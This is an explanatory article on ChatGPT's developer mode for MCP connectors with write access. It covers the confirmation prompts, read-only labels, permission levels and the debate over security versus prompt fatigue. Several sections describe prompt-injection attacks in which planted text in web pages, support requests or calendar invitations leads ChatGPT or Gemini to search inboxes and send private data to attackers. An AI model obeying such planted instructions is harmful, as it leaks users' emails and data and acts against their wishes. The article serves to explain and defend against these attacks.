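# ChatGPT Developer Mode: OpenAI's September 2025 Beta for MCP Connectors with Write Access

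## What OpenAI released and who could use it

Developer mode is a ChatGPT setting that lets the model use every tool on an outside server the user has connected, including tools that change or delete data. OpenAI released it as a beta on 10 September 2025. Before then, ChatGPT could look things up in a company's own systems through custom connectors, which customers set up themselves, but it could use only their search and document-fetching tools. Developer mode removed that limit, so ChatGPT could now send an invoice or update a ticket through a connected service when a user asked. OpenAI called the feature "powerful but dangerous", and by default ChatGPT waits for the user's approval before it makes a change.

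According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, the earlier custom connectors became available on 4 June 2025 to administrators on the Team plan, a workplace subscription. At first they worked only in deep research, ChatGPT's mode for long reports with citations. On 24 July, OpenAI let Team users search the same connectors from an ordinary chat, but ChatGPT still could not change anything through them.

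### The protocol and its parts

Developer mode uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and software. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, introduced MCP in November 2024 and compares it to a USB-C port, because a service that supports the standard once can work with many AI applications. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in March 2025 to support MCP across the company's products, according to VentureBeat. In May, OpenAI added MCP to its Responses API, which let programmers connect its models to MCP servers from their own software. The September release let users make these connections on the ChatGPT website in a few clicks.

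An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application. A tool is a single function, such as "create invoice", with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs. The MCP client is the part of the application (here, ChatGPT) that connects to servers and calls their tools. For example, Stripe can run a server for its payment service and a hobbyist can write one for a private database, and ChatGPT connects to both in the same way.

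Tool calls that only retrieve information, such as an account balance, are read actions, while those that create, change, send or delete something in the outside system are write actions. ChatGPT has no access to a tool's inner workings, so it relies on a read-only label that the server's developer attaches to the tool, and it treats any tool without that label as a write action.

### One request from start to finish

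According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's launch video showed ChatGPT checking a Stripe balance, preparing an invoice for a customer, waiting for the user to confirm and then creating the invoice.

The process begins before the user asks for anything. Once the user has added the server's address, ChatGPT requests a list of the server's tools. A developer in OpenAI's forum, writing in the launch thread *MCP server tools now in ChatGPT*, gave the form that this message should take:

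```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/list","params":{}}
```

This is JSON, a text format that puts data into labelled fields. The `method` field names the request, and the `id` number lets ChatGPT match the reply to the request. The server returns the names, descriptions and inputs of its tools, and the model receives these along with the user's messages.

When the user asks for the balance, the model picks the tool whose description fits and writes the inputs as JSON. ChatGPT sends them to the server in a second kind of message, `tools/call`. The server looks up the balance and returns it, and the model turns the result into a sentence in the chat.

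Creating an invoice follows the same steps, with an added confirmation. The model selects the invoice tool and fills in its inputs, which would include the customer and the amount. ChatGPT then shows a confirmation prompt, where the user can open the full JSON and check it. If the user approves, ChatGPT sends the call, and Stripe's server creates the invoice and returns the details to the conversation. The model only produces text, which the server acts on with the permissions the user granted at sign-in, so the model never accesses Stripe's records directly.

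In a second demonstration, ChatGPT processed a refund through a Stripe connector and then used one for Zapier, a service that links web applications, to notify the customer in a Slack message. The Stripe and Zapier servers needed no direct link because the refund result returned to the chat, where the model could use it to write the next call. Any set of connected services can be chained this way, and the user does not have to program the sequence in advance.

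The model has to choose the right tool, though, and OpenAI's advice to users suggests that it often needed help. The developer guide, *ChatGPT Developer mode*, recommends naming the exact tool in the request, forbidding the alternatives and specifying the order of calls. One example tells ChatGPT to prefer a calendar tool for meetings and not to use a similar reminders tool. OpenAI also asks server developers to include "Use this when…" in their tool descriptions, since the model has little other information to base its choice on.

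### Limits at launch

The beta was open to individual subscribers on the Plus plan, at $20 a month, and the Pro plan, at $200. It worked only on the web, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT with full access to Model Context Protocol*. It was off by default, and users had to turn it on under Settings, Connectors, Advanced. On launch day, the user meetpateltech posted OpenAI's guide to the programmers' site Hacker News under the title *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, and one of the first comments there said that a human had to approve what the tools do.

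ChatGPT could connect only to remote servers, those it could reach over the internet. Claude could also use servers running on the user's own computer, and one developer in the launch thread wanted ChatGPT to do the same, to query a private collection of notes. InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode*, from October 2025, quoted a Reddit user who recommended a tunnel as a workaround. A tunnel is a service, such as ngrok, that gives a program on a home computer a public web address.

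ChatGPT supported servers that used either no authentication or OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant one application access to another without sharing a password. It did not support servers that accept only a bearer token, a fixed secret string sent with each request. A developer with such a server asked in the forum how to set it up.

Users discovered other limits. Team workspaces still had only search and fetch. Developer mode did not work in project chats, which ChatGPT groups into folders with shared files, and one developer spent a few hours finding this out. Another found the new tools greyed out in every existing chat and had to start a new one.

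### Faults that developers reported

Developers also reported faults in the same forum thread. One developer's tools loaded correctly, but each call ended in an HTTP 424 error, and the server's log showed ChatGPT disconnecting partway through. The calls worked after the developer changed the tools to return plain text instead of structured objects. Another wrote that calls failed "99% of the time", with ChatGPT listing the tools and then replying that the one it needed was not available. A third, whose server had more than 70 tools, got much better results after switching off about half of them.

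ChatGPT also failed to retrieve a file that one server returned. It looked for the file at a location on its own system where no such file existed, and it could not fetch the copy at a public web address either. In another case, ChatGPT skipped the `tools/list` request and sent a malformed message to a different part of the server, so no tool ran. One user watched ChatGPT call the right Jira tool, receive the right data and then make up the summary.

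These are individual reports, and nobody in the thread measured how common the faults were. Several of the developers found that the same server worked with Claude or with MCP Inspector, a program for checking servers, which suggests that ChatGPT's new client caused those faults. But one developer traced a failed ChatGPT sign-in to an error in the server's own OAuth settings, which Claude had tolerated.

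### New plans and new names

OpenAI extended the feature to workplaces within weeks. On 17 October 2025, it announced full MCP support, with connectors that could both read and write, for workspaces on the Business plan, which it had renamed from Team on 29 August. InfoQ's October report already listed Pro, Plus, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts as eligible.

According to OpenAI's help article *Developer mode, apps and full MCP connectors in ChatGPT*, as it stood on 7 December 2025, only administrators and owners could use developer mode on the Business plan, and each had to turn it on themselves. Enterprise and Edu administrators could also grant it to selected members. On all three plans, an administrator or owner had to publish a connector before the rest of the workspace could use it.

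On 18 December 2025 OpenAI began to call connectors "apps" and listed them in a new app directory. On 18 May 2026 it dropped the "Beta" label from the directory and from the screens for creating an app, and said that only the label had changed. On 9 July 2026 it replaced the app directory with a Plugin Directory, leaving existing connections as they were. An app links ChatGPT to an outside service, as OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains, while a plugin is a package that can hold apps, reusable instructions known as skills, or both.

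The developer mode switch, which was under OpenAI's Apps settings in June 2026, had also moved to "Security and login" by September. By late November, users of the new Plugins page no longer needed this account-wide setting. According to OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin*, the user instead chooses "Add custom MCP server", enters the server's address, sets up sign-in and ticks a box to accept a risk warning for that server.

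By 22 November 2026, OpenAI had lifted some of the launch limits but not all. According to that day's version of its help article *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, custom servers still work only on the web, and deep research still has only read access. ChatGPT still cannot connect directly to a program on the user's computer, but OpenAI now offers its own tunnel, Secure MCP Tunnel, which reaches a private server without opening it to the public internet. Business administrators can now refresh a connector's list of tools, whereas in 2025 they had to rebuild and republish the connector to change its tools.

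### Do Plus and Pro users have write access?

OpenAI's developer guide and help article differ on which accounts get write access. A copy of the guide from 24 September 2026 lists developer mode as available to Pro, Plus, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts, with support for "all tools, both read and write". The help article of 22 November 2026 limits full MCP to Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts. It limits Pro users to connecting custom servers with read and fetch permissions, and does not mention Plus in its answer on who gets full MCP.

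The help article is the newer page, but this does not show which page is right, because the disagreement is old. OpenAI had already published the limit on Pro by 7 December 2025, and the developer guide still had the longer list of plans in June and September 2026. OpenAI's December 2025 plan table gives some support to the stricter answer. It lists custom connectors for all the paid plans but attaches the note about full MCP support only to Business and Enterprise/Edu.

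OpenAI's release notes do not resolve the question either. The October 2025 entry announcing full MCP for Business does not mention personal plans. The *ChatGPT release notes* from 21 September to 30 October 2026 have no entry on the question, nor do the *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* from 9 September to 26 October.

Software vendors have interpreted OpenAI's pages differently. Boomi, which sells integration software, tells its customers that Plus and Pro users can connect custom servers only for reading. Coworker's guide *ChatGPT MCP* (2026) suggests that OpenAI uses one name for both a personal switch for individual subscribers and a publishing system for workplaces. That would explain why the lists of plans differ, but it fits badly with the December 2025 help article, where OpenAI wrote that Pro users had read and fetch permissions "in developer mode", which is the personal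 switch.

In the forum thread *Write actions blocked on custom MCP server*, the owner of a paid Business workspace reported that read tools worked but every write call failed before it reached the server, with a message citing OpenAI's safety checks. One reply cited the help pages, which listed Business, Enterprise and Edu as the plans with write access, while another said that write actions were available to everyone.

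Plus and Pro subscribers had write access at launch, according to VentureBeat and The Decoder, and both of OpenAI's pages list it for the workplace plans in late 2026. It is unclear whether individual subscribers still have it for custom servers, and a developer who depends on it would have to test an account to find out. On 3 December 2025, however, OpenAI released a connector for Atlassian, the maker of Jira, that could create Jira issues from a chat, and offered it to Plus and Pro users too.

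## OpenAI's position: warn the user and ask before each change

OpenAI argues that people who understand the risks of developer mode should be able to use it, as long as ChatGPT warns them and asks before it changes anything. OpenAI intends the feature for developers "who understand how to safely configure and test apps". The beta was off by default and developers had to add each server themselves, so few people were likely to get write access by accident. Developers could also open any call and read exactly what ChatGPT had sent and received.

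In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, posted on 13 February 2026, OpenAI says that ChatGPT is more useful when it can reach a user's apps, but that the industry's defences do not yet fully cover some of the risks. OpenAI expects some users to accept those risks and thinks the decision should be theirs. This argument is most convincing for a developer who tests a private server on dummy data, where a mistaken write does little harm.

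OpenAI also has its own defences, which its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes for business customers. It trains its models to rank instructions from OpenAI and from developers above text found in documents. It also blocks known malicious domains and runs automated checks on tool calls. It keeps sign-in tokens out of the text the model receives, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract them through the model. But OpenAI does not vet custom servers, so the user or an administrator has to judge whether a server is safe to connect.

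### The three dangers in OpenAI's guide

OpenAI's developer guide lists three dangers: prompt injection, model mistakes that destroy data, and malicious servers that steal information. All three were already in the launch version of the guide, which VentureBeat quoted.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the model reads, to make the model act against the user's wishes. It works because tool results and web pages reach the model as text, just as the user's request does, and the model can mistake one for the other. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*, a guide for server developers, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to check their calendar and recent emails and then pick a restaurant. While searching the web, ChatGPT finds a comment that tells it to look for a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to the attacker's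 website.

ChatGPT can damage data by mistake, even when no attacker is involved. For example, it might pick the wrong customer record and overwrite it. The server would carry out the change because the user's sign-in allows it.

A malicious server can steal information because its operator receives whatever ChatGPT sends in a call. OpenAI therefore recommends official servers, such as the one Stripe runs at mcp.stripe.com, over a stranger's server for the same service. It concedes that few official servers exist. If a service has none, OpenAI suggests that users may consider an intermediary's server after checking how it handles their data.

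A confirmation prompt can stop a bad write, whether it comes from a mistake or an attack. It protects less against a malicious server, which can also collect data through calls that need no approval.

### When ChatGPT asks

The confirmation rules in OpenAI's developer guide are short:

- ChatGPT asks before each write action by default.
- The user can expand any tool call and read the full JSON of its input and output.
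- The user can have ChatGPT remember an approval or a refusal for one tool, for the rest of that conversation.
- In a new conversation, ChatGPT asks again. It also asks again on later turns if the user refreshes the same conversation.

A remembered approval applies to the tool, whatever inputs the model later gives it. If a user approves a $50 invoice and lets ChatGPT remember the choice, ChatGPT could then create a $5,000 invoice in the same conversation without asking. OpenAI advises users to let ChatGPT remember approvals only for applications they know and trust to make further changes without approval. This advice addresses only part of the risk. The model writes the inputs, so an instruction hidden in a document could alter them even when the application is trustworthy.

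The protocol's own recommendations go further than OpenAI's default. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools, recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. ChatGPT's default follows both recommendations for write actions, but it runs read actions without a prompt, so the user may see their inputs only after ChatGPT has sent them.

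### The read-only label

Whether ChatGPT asks depends largely on the read-only label, which the protocol calls `readOnlyHint`. On a tool that looks up a balance, it could appear like this (the example omits the tool's description and inputs):

```
{"name": "get_balance", "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true}}
```

ChatGPT treats unlabelled tools as write actions, which follows the protocol's defaults. In a blog post for Model Context Protocol (2026), the protocol's maintainers explain that clients should assume an unlabelled tool changes things, perhaps destructively, and reaches outside systems. If a developer forgets to label a read-only tool, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, which is a much smaller problem than an unapproved deletion. Many servers have no labels, so their users may have to approve harmless look-ups.

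The opposite error is more serious. A developer can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, by mistake or on purpose, and ChatGPT cannot verify the label. OpenAI admits that writes can occur even when a server has tagged the action as read-only, and concludes that users must be especially sure they trust the server.

Under the specification, clients "must" treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* has similar wording for programmers: clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on labels from untrusted servers.

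The protocol's designers argued over this when they introduced the labels. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore all labels from untrusted servers. According to the Model Context Protocol post, they compromised by making every label a hint that clients treat as untrusted by default. Each client can then give the hints more or less weight based on what is known about the server.

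The maintainers write that, in practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user decides to install it. ChatGPT seems to do the same. OpenAI tells users to connect only servers they know and trust, and its developer guide mentions no further test before ChatGPT accepts the label. This is arguably consistent with the specification, but it means the label offers no protection when a user trusts the wrong server. The maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment).

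### What trust in a developer does not cover

OpenAI's guide for server writers also has a table of six risks. For each one, OpenAI answers whether trusting the server's developer makes the user safe. In condensed form:

| Risk | Does trusting the developer make it safe? | OpenAI's main advice |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants instructions in data that ChatGPT reads through the server | No | Avoid servers that may hold untrusted content, and limit who has access |
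| A tool requests more personal data than the user wants to share | Not necessarily | Check the inputs that each tool requests |
| Instructions from another source make ChatGPT fetch private data from this server for an attacker | No | Limit who can reach sensitive data |
| Planted instructions make ChatGPT leak data through a write action | No | Review each write action |
| Planted instructions make ChatGPT leak data through a read action, which a malicious server records | Mostly, if the developer also labels tools correctly | Use only servers from trusted developers |
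| Planted instructions make ChatGPT carry out a harmful or destructive change | No | Review each write action, and limit who has access |

OpenAI's customer-support example illustrates the first row. A company connects ChatGPT to its support system through a server that an honest developer wrote. Anyone can send the company a support request, so an attacker can send one with instructions hidden in it. When an employee asks ChatGPT to summarise the day's requests, the server correctly returns all of them, and the attacker's instructions reach the model even though the developer has done nothing wrong.

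The attack can then spread to other services. The planted text might include instructions for ChatGPT to look up private data on a different server and put it in a reply to the support request, which would go to the attacker posing as the customer. OpenAI warns that any write action whose effects an attacker can observe could leak data this way. Sending the reply is a write action, so by default ChatGPT asks the employee to confirm it, and the employee has to notice the private data in the text.

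To guard against planted instructions, OpenAI tells users not to use a server that could contain malicious or untrusted user input, even if they trust its developer. Taken literally, this rules out custom servers for most email inboxes and support queues, which are among the more obvious things to connect to an assistant.

The flight-booking example concerns reading. An employer's booking server offers a tool that retrieves a flight schedule, but the tool also requests a summary of the conversation, the user's annual income and the user's home address. If ChatGPT has this information, it may fill in the fields. A call could look like this, where only the last three input names come from OpenAI's example:

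```
{"name": "get_flight_schedule",
 "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-14",
               "summaryOfConversation": "...",
               "userAnnualIncome": "...",
               "userHomeAddress": "..."}}
```

The tool changes nothing in the booking system, so its read-only label is accurate and ChatGPT does not ask for confirmation by default. But the request still sends the personal data outside ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that the developer may be honest and consider the data reasonable to ask for. It therefore recommends reviewing each tool's inputs when installing the server, which is more important because ChatGPT may not prompt the user later.

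In *Security & Privacy*, OpenAI also tells server developers to request only the access they need and to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. Developers should check every input on the server, even when the model supplied it, and require human confirmation for irreversible operations.

### Permission levels

By late 2026, OpenAI had added a choice of settings to the original rule. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels, although not every account or app offers all of them:

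- "Always ask": ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything in the app.
- "Allow read actions": ChatGPT reads freely and asks before it makes changes, as in the 2025 default.
- "Allow low-risk actions": ChatGPT approves low-risk actions itself. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
- "Allow all actions": ChatGPT carries out supported actions without further prompts.

OpenAI warns that the last level carries elevated risk, and it leaves that level out of the standard menus that set a default for a whole account or workspace. A user may still find it in the settings for a single app or connected account.

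An action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending a message, editing or deleting a record, changing who can see a file, and making a purchase. This list is not exhaustive, so a user who chooses "Allow low-risk actions" cannot always know in advance whether an action will need extra review.

The confirmation prompt has also changed. Some personal users now see an "Always allow" button, which lets later actions run without further prompts. The developer guide, by contrast, describes a remembered approval that lasts for one conversation. OpenAI does not offer the button to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

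However, OpenAI has limited what users can approve, which departs somewhat from the argument that they should decide for themselves. According to OpenAI's help article on custom servers, ChatGPT may block some especially risky actions instead of asking. That may explain the write calls that failed in a Business workspace with a message about safety checks.

### Elevated Risk labels and Lockdown Mode

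OpenAI introduced both measures in its February 2026 post. In ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex, the "Elevated Risk" label marks features whose dangers the industry cannot yet fully control. A mid-2026 copy of OpenAI's developer mode guide had the label at the top.

OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* also describes the labeled features as optional early access, not covered by the standard representations and warranties for its generally available services. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use.

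Lockdown Mode is a stricter setting for people who handle sensitive data, and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users. OpenAI first offered it on Enterprise, Edu and similar plans, and began extending it to personal and self-serve Business accounts on 4 June 2026. It turns off deep research and agent mode, and it limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT sends no live requests to outside sites. These restrictions apply whether or not the model detects an attack.

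Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last step of a data theft, when the data leaves ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, planted instructions can still reach the model through an uploaded file or a stored web page and make its answer wrong. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode stops every leak, and a user can turn it off for a single chat.

On personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks write actions in apps and live access to outside services when these conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable apps or MCP servers, so administrators must choose which actions to allow. OpenAI advises them against allowing write actions, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker will not see the result. A reply to a support request would fail that test. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of leaking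 data, but it can supply the private data that an attacker wants.

### Checks on each server

On the new Plugins page, OpenAI has replaced the account-wide switch with a risk warning for each custom server, which the user accepts by selecting "I understand and want to continue". This puts the warning next to the server it concerns, but it also removes a step that had marked the feature as meant for developers. The warning helps only if the user reads it and can judge the server's risk.

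Workspaces also have a protection against developers who win approval for harmless tools and then add a dangerous one. When an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT stores what OpenAI calls a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. If the developer later adds a tool or an input, the change does not take effect until an administrator reviews and publishes it. On Enterprise and Edu plans, new actions start switched off, and administrators see changes to existing actions side by side with the old version.

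The snapshot holds the tools' descriptions, but their code stays on the developer's server, so a developer could change what a tool does without changing its description. Because the snapshot is frozen, calls can also fail after an incompatible update, and ChatGPT does not notify the administrator. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a setting that lets administrators skip the review of new tools by enabling all new actions automatically, for apps that support it.

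Enterprise administrators can also restrict the inputs a tool accepts. In an example from the OpenAI whitepaper, an administrator limits the recipient field of an email tool to addresses at approved domains. Even if planted instructions cause the model to address an email to an attacker, the rule blocks the call. Unlike a confirmation prompt, the restriction does not rely on an employee noticing the wrong address.

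### Does ChatGPT always ask before a write?

OpenAI is inconsistent about whether ChatGPT always asks before a write action. It states in its guide for server writers that ChatGPT "currently requires manual confirmation in any conversation" before such actions. It writes in its help article on custom servers only that ChatGPT "may ask", depending on the app's permissions, the context and the possible impact.

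In its June whitepaper, OpenAI says it designed write operations on custom servers to "always require explicit user confirmation". But it also says administrators can choose among several rules for connected apps, including one under which ChatGPT asks only before important or sensitive actions.

The guide for server writers has been at least partly updated, since it describes the new Plugins page and the warning for each server. But its sentence on manual confirmation fits the 2025 rule better than the current settings, because "Allow all actions" is meant to remove the prompts. The "may ask" wording is therefore the safer description of ChatGPT in late 2026.

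Where the choice is available, a user who wants to approve changes can select "Allow read actions". Only "Always ask" would also let the user stop a write that the server's developer has labelled read-only, or a read that sends out too much personal data.

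## The critics: stronger limits or fewer prompts

Security critics argue that OpenAI's warnings and confirmation prompts cannot stop a determined attacker, because people ignore warnings and approve prompts without reading them. But developers and office workers who use connectors for routine jobs complain that ChatGPT asks for confirmation too often.

### Willison and the lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022, wrote "Wow this is dangerous" on launch day in *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, the Hacker News thread about OpenAI's guide. He granted that OpenAI gave plenty of warnings but doubted that people would take much notice of them. He was also confident that most people experimenting with MCP did not fully understand how prompt injection works. He offered no figures for either claim. If he is right, OpenAI's argument that informed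 users should decide for themselves applies to only a minority of those who turn the feature on.

Three months earlier, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) had named three ingredients that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world, which could carry the data to the attacker

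If all three are present, planted text can make the model fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but planted text could still make ChatGPT do other harm, such as deleting records.

Connectors that are harmless alone can together supply the three ingredients. Suppose a user connects one server that reads public web pages and another that reads a company database. The web server holds nothing private, and no outsider can write to the database. In one conversation, however, ChatGPT could read instructions planted on a web page, query the database and put the answer into the address of the next page it requests. The attacker, who owns that site, would then find the data in its logs. Both servers would have worked as intended, and both tools could be correctly labelled as read-only, in which case ChatGPT would not ask for approval by default.

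A commenter in the Hacker News thread gave a similar example, in which an agent puts internal data into a web search. Another commenter, cedws, suggested assuming that any tool can call any other. Under that assumption, adding one tool with untrusted output exposes all the rest.

An attack of this kind worked against ChatGPT in 2023 through plugins, an earlier type of add-on. According to Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used the WebPilot plugin to open a page with planted instructions. The instructions made ChatGPT fetch the user's latest email through the Zapier plugin, then use WebPilot again to send the contents to a web address.

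Willison notes that software companies promptly fixed most of the similar flaws in their own products, usually by closing the route that let data out. They cannot do this when users combine tools themselves, as MCP encourages them to do. Some connectors create the same risk on their own. An email connector that can read and send has access to private messages, receives text from strangers and can write to anyone.

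### Which ingredient to remove

OpenAI tells users to avoid servers that may hold untrusted content. Cursor, which makes a code editor, gave similar advice in August 2025 after the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack that began with a support email. The email automatically became a Jira ticket, and text planted in it could make Cursor leak an access token. In *39 posts tagged “model-context-protocol”*, Willison considers the advice hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to put text in front of a model.

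He generally prefers to block the route by which data could leave, so he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode in a June 2026 entry on his blog page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. He liked that its limits on outgoing requests do not depend on a model's judgement. But he also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined data thief.

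Willison has less faith in products that try to detect malicious text. In his view, a filter that catches 99% of attacks still fails, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. In September 2025, The Economist proposed that AI engineers work like Victorian bridge-builders, who built in extra strength because they could not trust their iron. Willison mostly accepted the comparison for building software on unpredictable models, but not for security, where an adversary searches for the weak point. His standard may be stricter than some connectors need, since a company might reasonably accept a 1% failure rate for a connector to its lunch menu, though hardly for one to its payroll.

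### Replies on Hacker News

Several people in the Hacker News thread defended the release. One, moralestapia, pointed out that OpenAI's opening paragraph already called the feature dangerous, and added, "Just let doers do and step aside!" Willison replied that he wanted them to do it "with their eyes open".

Others saw no new danger. The user bdesimone, who had been waiting for full MCP support before using GPT-5 every day, thought it unfair to single out ChatGPT when other companies had already released the same thing. The user samuel said that GPT actions, an older way to connect customised versions of ChatGPT to outside services, had allowed mostly the same functions. Willison agreed that the danger was the same as with any other MCP client, but he objected to OpenAI bringing it to a consumer app. He hoped the option's "scary name" would put many people off. darkamaul thought the hidden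 switch would at least reduce accidental use. That defence has since weakened because users of the 2026 Plugins page no longer need the switch.

One commenter, nullbyte808, thought the dangers were overstated as long as users gave the model only non-privileged data, kept snapshots of their disk and banned certain commands. Another, robinhood, compared developer mode to "Yolo mode" in Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, which runs commands without asking, and reported using that mode for months without worry. Someone else replied that they ran it only inside an isolated container because they would be responsible for any damage to their employer's live systems. These precautions suit a computer that the user controls, but a disk snapshot cannot recall an email or reverse a refund in Stripe.

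The user 3vidence preferred to use MCP only to retrieve data. This limit would prevent most destructive mistakes but would not stop data from leaking through a web address or a search query.

One sceptic asked how many real attacks had used MCP. Willison was surprised that no company had yet suffered a headline-grabbing loss from prompt injection, and he expected most companies to ignore the risk until one did. Another commenter thought victims might never notice such attacks, or might not disclose them. The lack of known losses in September 2025 was therefore weak evidence of safety, but it meant critics had to argue mainly from demonstrations.

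### The calendar invitation

Eito Miyamura, founder of the security company EdisonWatch, gave one such demonstration on 12 September 2025, two days after the launch. Miyamura showed how an attacker who knew only a ChatGPT user's email address could steal that user's emails. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* describes the steps.

The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation that contains instructions for ChatGPT. The victim does not have to accept the invitation. When the victim asks ChatGPT to check the calendar and help prepare for the day, ChatGPT reads the invitation and follows the instructions, searching the inbox for sensitive information and emailing what it finds to the attacker.

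The demonstration required developer mode, and the user had to approve ChatGPT's actions manually. Under the rules in OpenAI's developer guide, the prompts would fall as follows:

| Step | Type of action | Does ChatGPT ask by default? | Effect of a remembered approval for that tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invitation arrives | None in ChatGPT | No | None |
| ChatGPT reads the calendar | Read | Only if the tool lacks a read-only label | ChatGPT reads it without asking |
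| ChatGPT searches the inbox | Read | Only if the tool lacks a read-only label | ChatGPT searches it without asking |
| ChatGPT emails the attacker | Write | Yes | ChatGPT sends the email without asking |

A prompt to read the calendar would not look suspicious, since the victim has just asked for that. The email prompt is the best chance to stop the theft, because preparing for the day doesn't require emailing a stranger. But a user who had sent routine emails earlier in the conversation and let ChatGPT remember the approval would never see that prompt.

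Miyamura's company sells monitoring and policy enforcement for AI systems that use company software, so it benefits when customers worry about such attacks. But OpenAI's own guide for server developers warns of the same pattern, and SecurityWeek reports that nobody notified OpenAI of the finding because it belonged to a known class of flaws.

Google's Gemini has shown the same flaw. In August 2025, the security company SafeBreach used calendar invitations against it to steal emails, delete events and control home appliances. Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) describes a later attack in which the planted instructions took effect when the user asked for a summary of the day's meetings. Gemini then copied the details of all the user's meetings into a new calendar event. The researchers bypassed Google Calendar's privacy controls this way, without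 sending any email.

### Decision fatigue

Miyamura thought the attack could still do harm even though it required the user's approval. "Decision fatigue is a real thing," the founder told SecurityWeek, and ordinary people who trust the AI will "click approve, approve, approve".

The argument is that extra prompts can make each one less effective because users get into the habit of approving them. Nearly all the prompts a user sees are for actions the user wanted, so approving is nearly always right and reading each one closely seems a waste of time. A malicious call appears in the same kind of box as the harmless ones. A commenter in the Hacker News thread predicted that after a hundred prompts a user would approve even a command to erase the whole disk.

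Miyamura and the commenter argued from experience rather than measurements, and their argument applies less to someone who sees one prompt a week than to someone who sees fifty a day. Still, Willison had come to the same view by August 2026, when he wrote that "Confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them safe.

### Requests for fewer prompts

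The heaviest users of connectors see the most confirmation prompts, and many want to turn the prompts off. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Feature Request*, a developer wrote that constant confirmations made MCP connectors unusable for continuous work such as database queries and automated pipelines. The developer proposed keeping manual confirmation as the default but letting developers mark connectors they trusted as "always allow", a setting ChatGPT would remember across conversations.

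Several others agreed. One user on the Business plan reported that ChatGPT had begun to ask for confirmation before every call and to describe query-only tools as write tools, even though the server had labelled them read-only. If the report is accurate, ChatGPT was not following OpenAI's stated rule, and the prompts protected the user from very little.

Office work produces the same complaint. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, another forum user described using ChatGPT to maintain a list of planned work in Notion, a note-taking and project tool. ChatGPT often updated fields such as "Sprint", "Status" and "Estimates", and asked each time. The user always approved, and suggested several narrower permissions:

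- always allow one specific action in a connector
- always allow updates to selected databases or pages
- allow bulk updates to page fields for the next 30 minutes
- ask only before destructive actions

The user wanted these settings to be optional, visible and easy to revoke.

Wojciech (2025) complained on Zapier's forum, in *Zapier AI Actions in ChatGPT*, that every action needed a click. A Zapier specialist suggested unticking a box that requires a preview, but Wojciech had already done so and ChatGPT still required confirmation. The complaint was about Zapier's older AI Actions, which the company was replacing with an MCP server. Wojciech wanted a personal assistant that could also work in the car, where typing was impossible. Having to click defeats that purpose, although a driver is also badly placed to check what an assistant is about to send.

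In the OpenAI forum thread *Should AI workflows advance without human approval?*, participants defended human approval at each important step because it can catch an invented or compromised result before later steps build on it. They did not ask for approval of every step, so their position is compatible with the Notion user's proposals.

### How each remedy affects the other problem

Standing approvals would solve the developers' problem but also make the attacker's work easier. If a user always allows an email connector, the last step of the calendar attack runs without a prompt in every conversation. The Notion user's fourth option would also let the email through if ChatGPT applied it literally, because sending an email isn't destructive. However, the user's post lists external sharing as a separate risk category, which suggests the user would still want a prompt for it.

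Stricter limits can cause problems too. If OpenAI added more prompts in response to its critics, it would worsen the fatigue they complain about and give users a reason to turn prompts off altogether. Removing one of the three ingredients avoids this but also removes useful functions. For example, an assistant that cannot send anything cannot answer a support request.

Letting users approve one action on one database would help both sides. The Notion user could let ChatGPT change the "Status" field in a single project list without asking, while ChatGPT would still ask before it edited another database, shared a page or sent an email. Without further approval, planted instructions could then do little more than change status labels in that list. Sign-in permissions cannot always be that specific. As bdesimone noted in the Hacker News thread, they are fixed and coarse, while the model's tasks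 keep changing. ChatGPT itself would therefore have to check each call's inputs against the user's rule.

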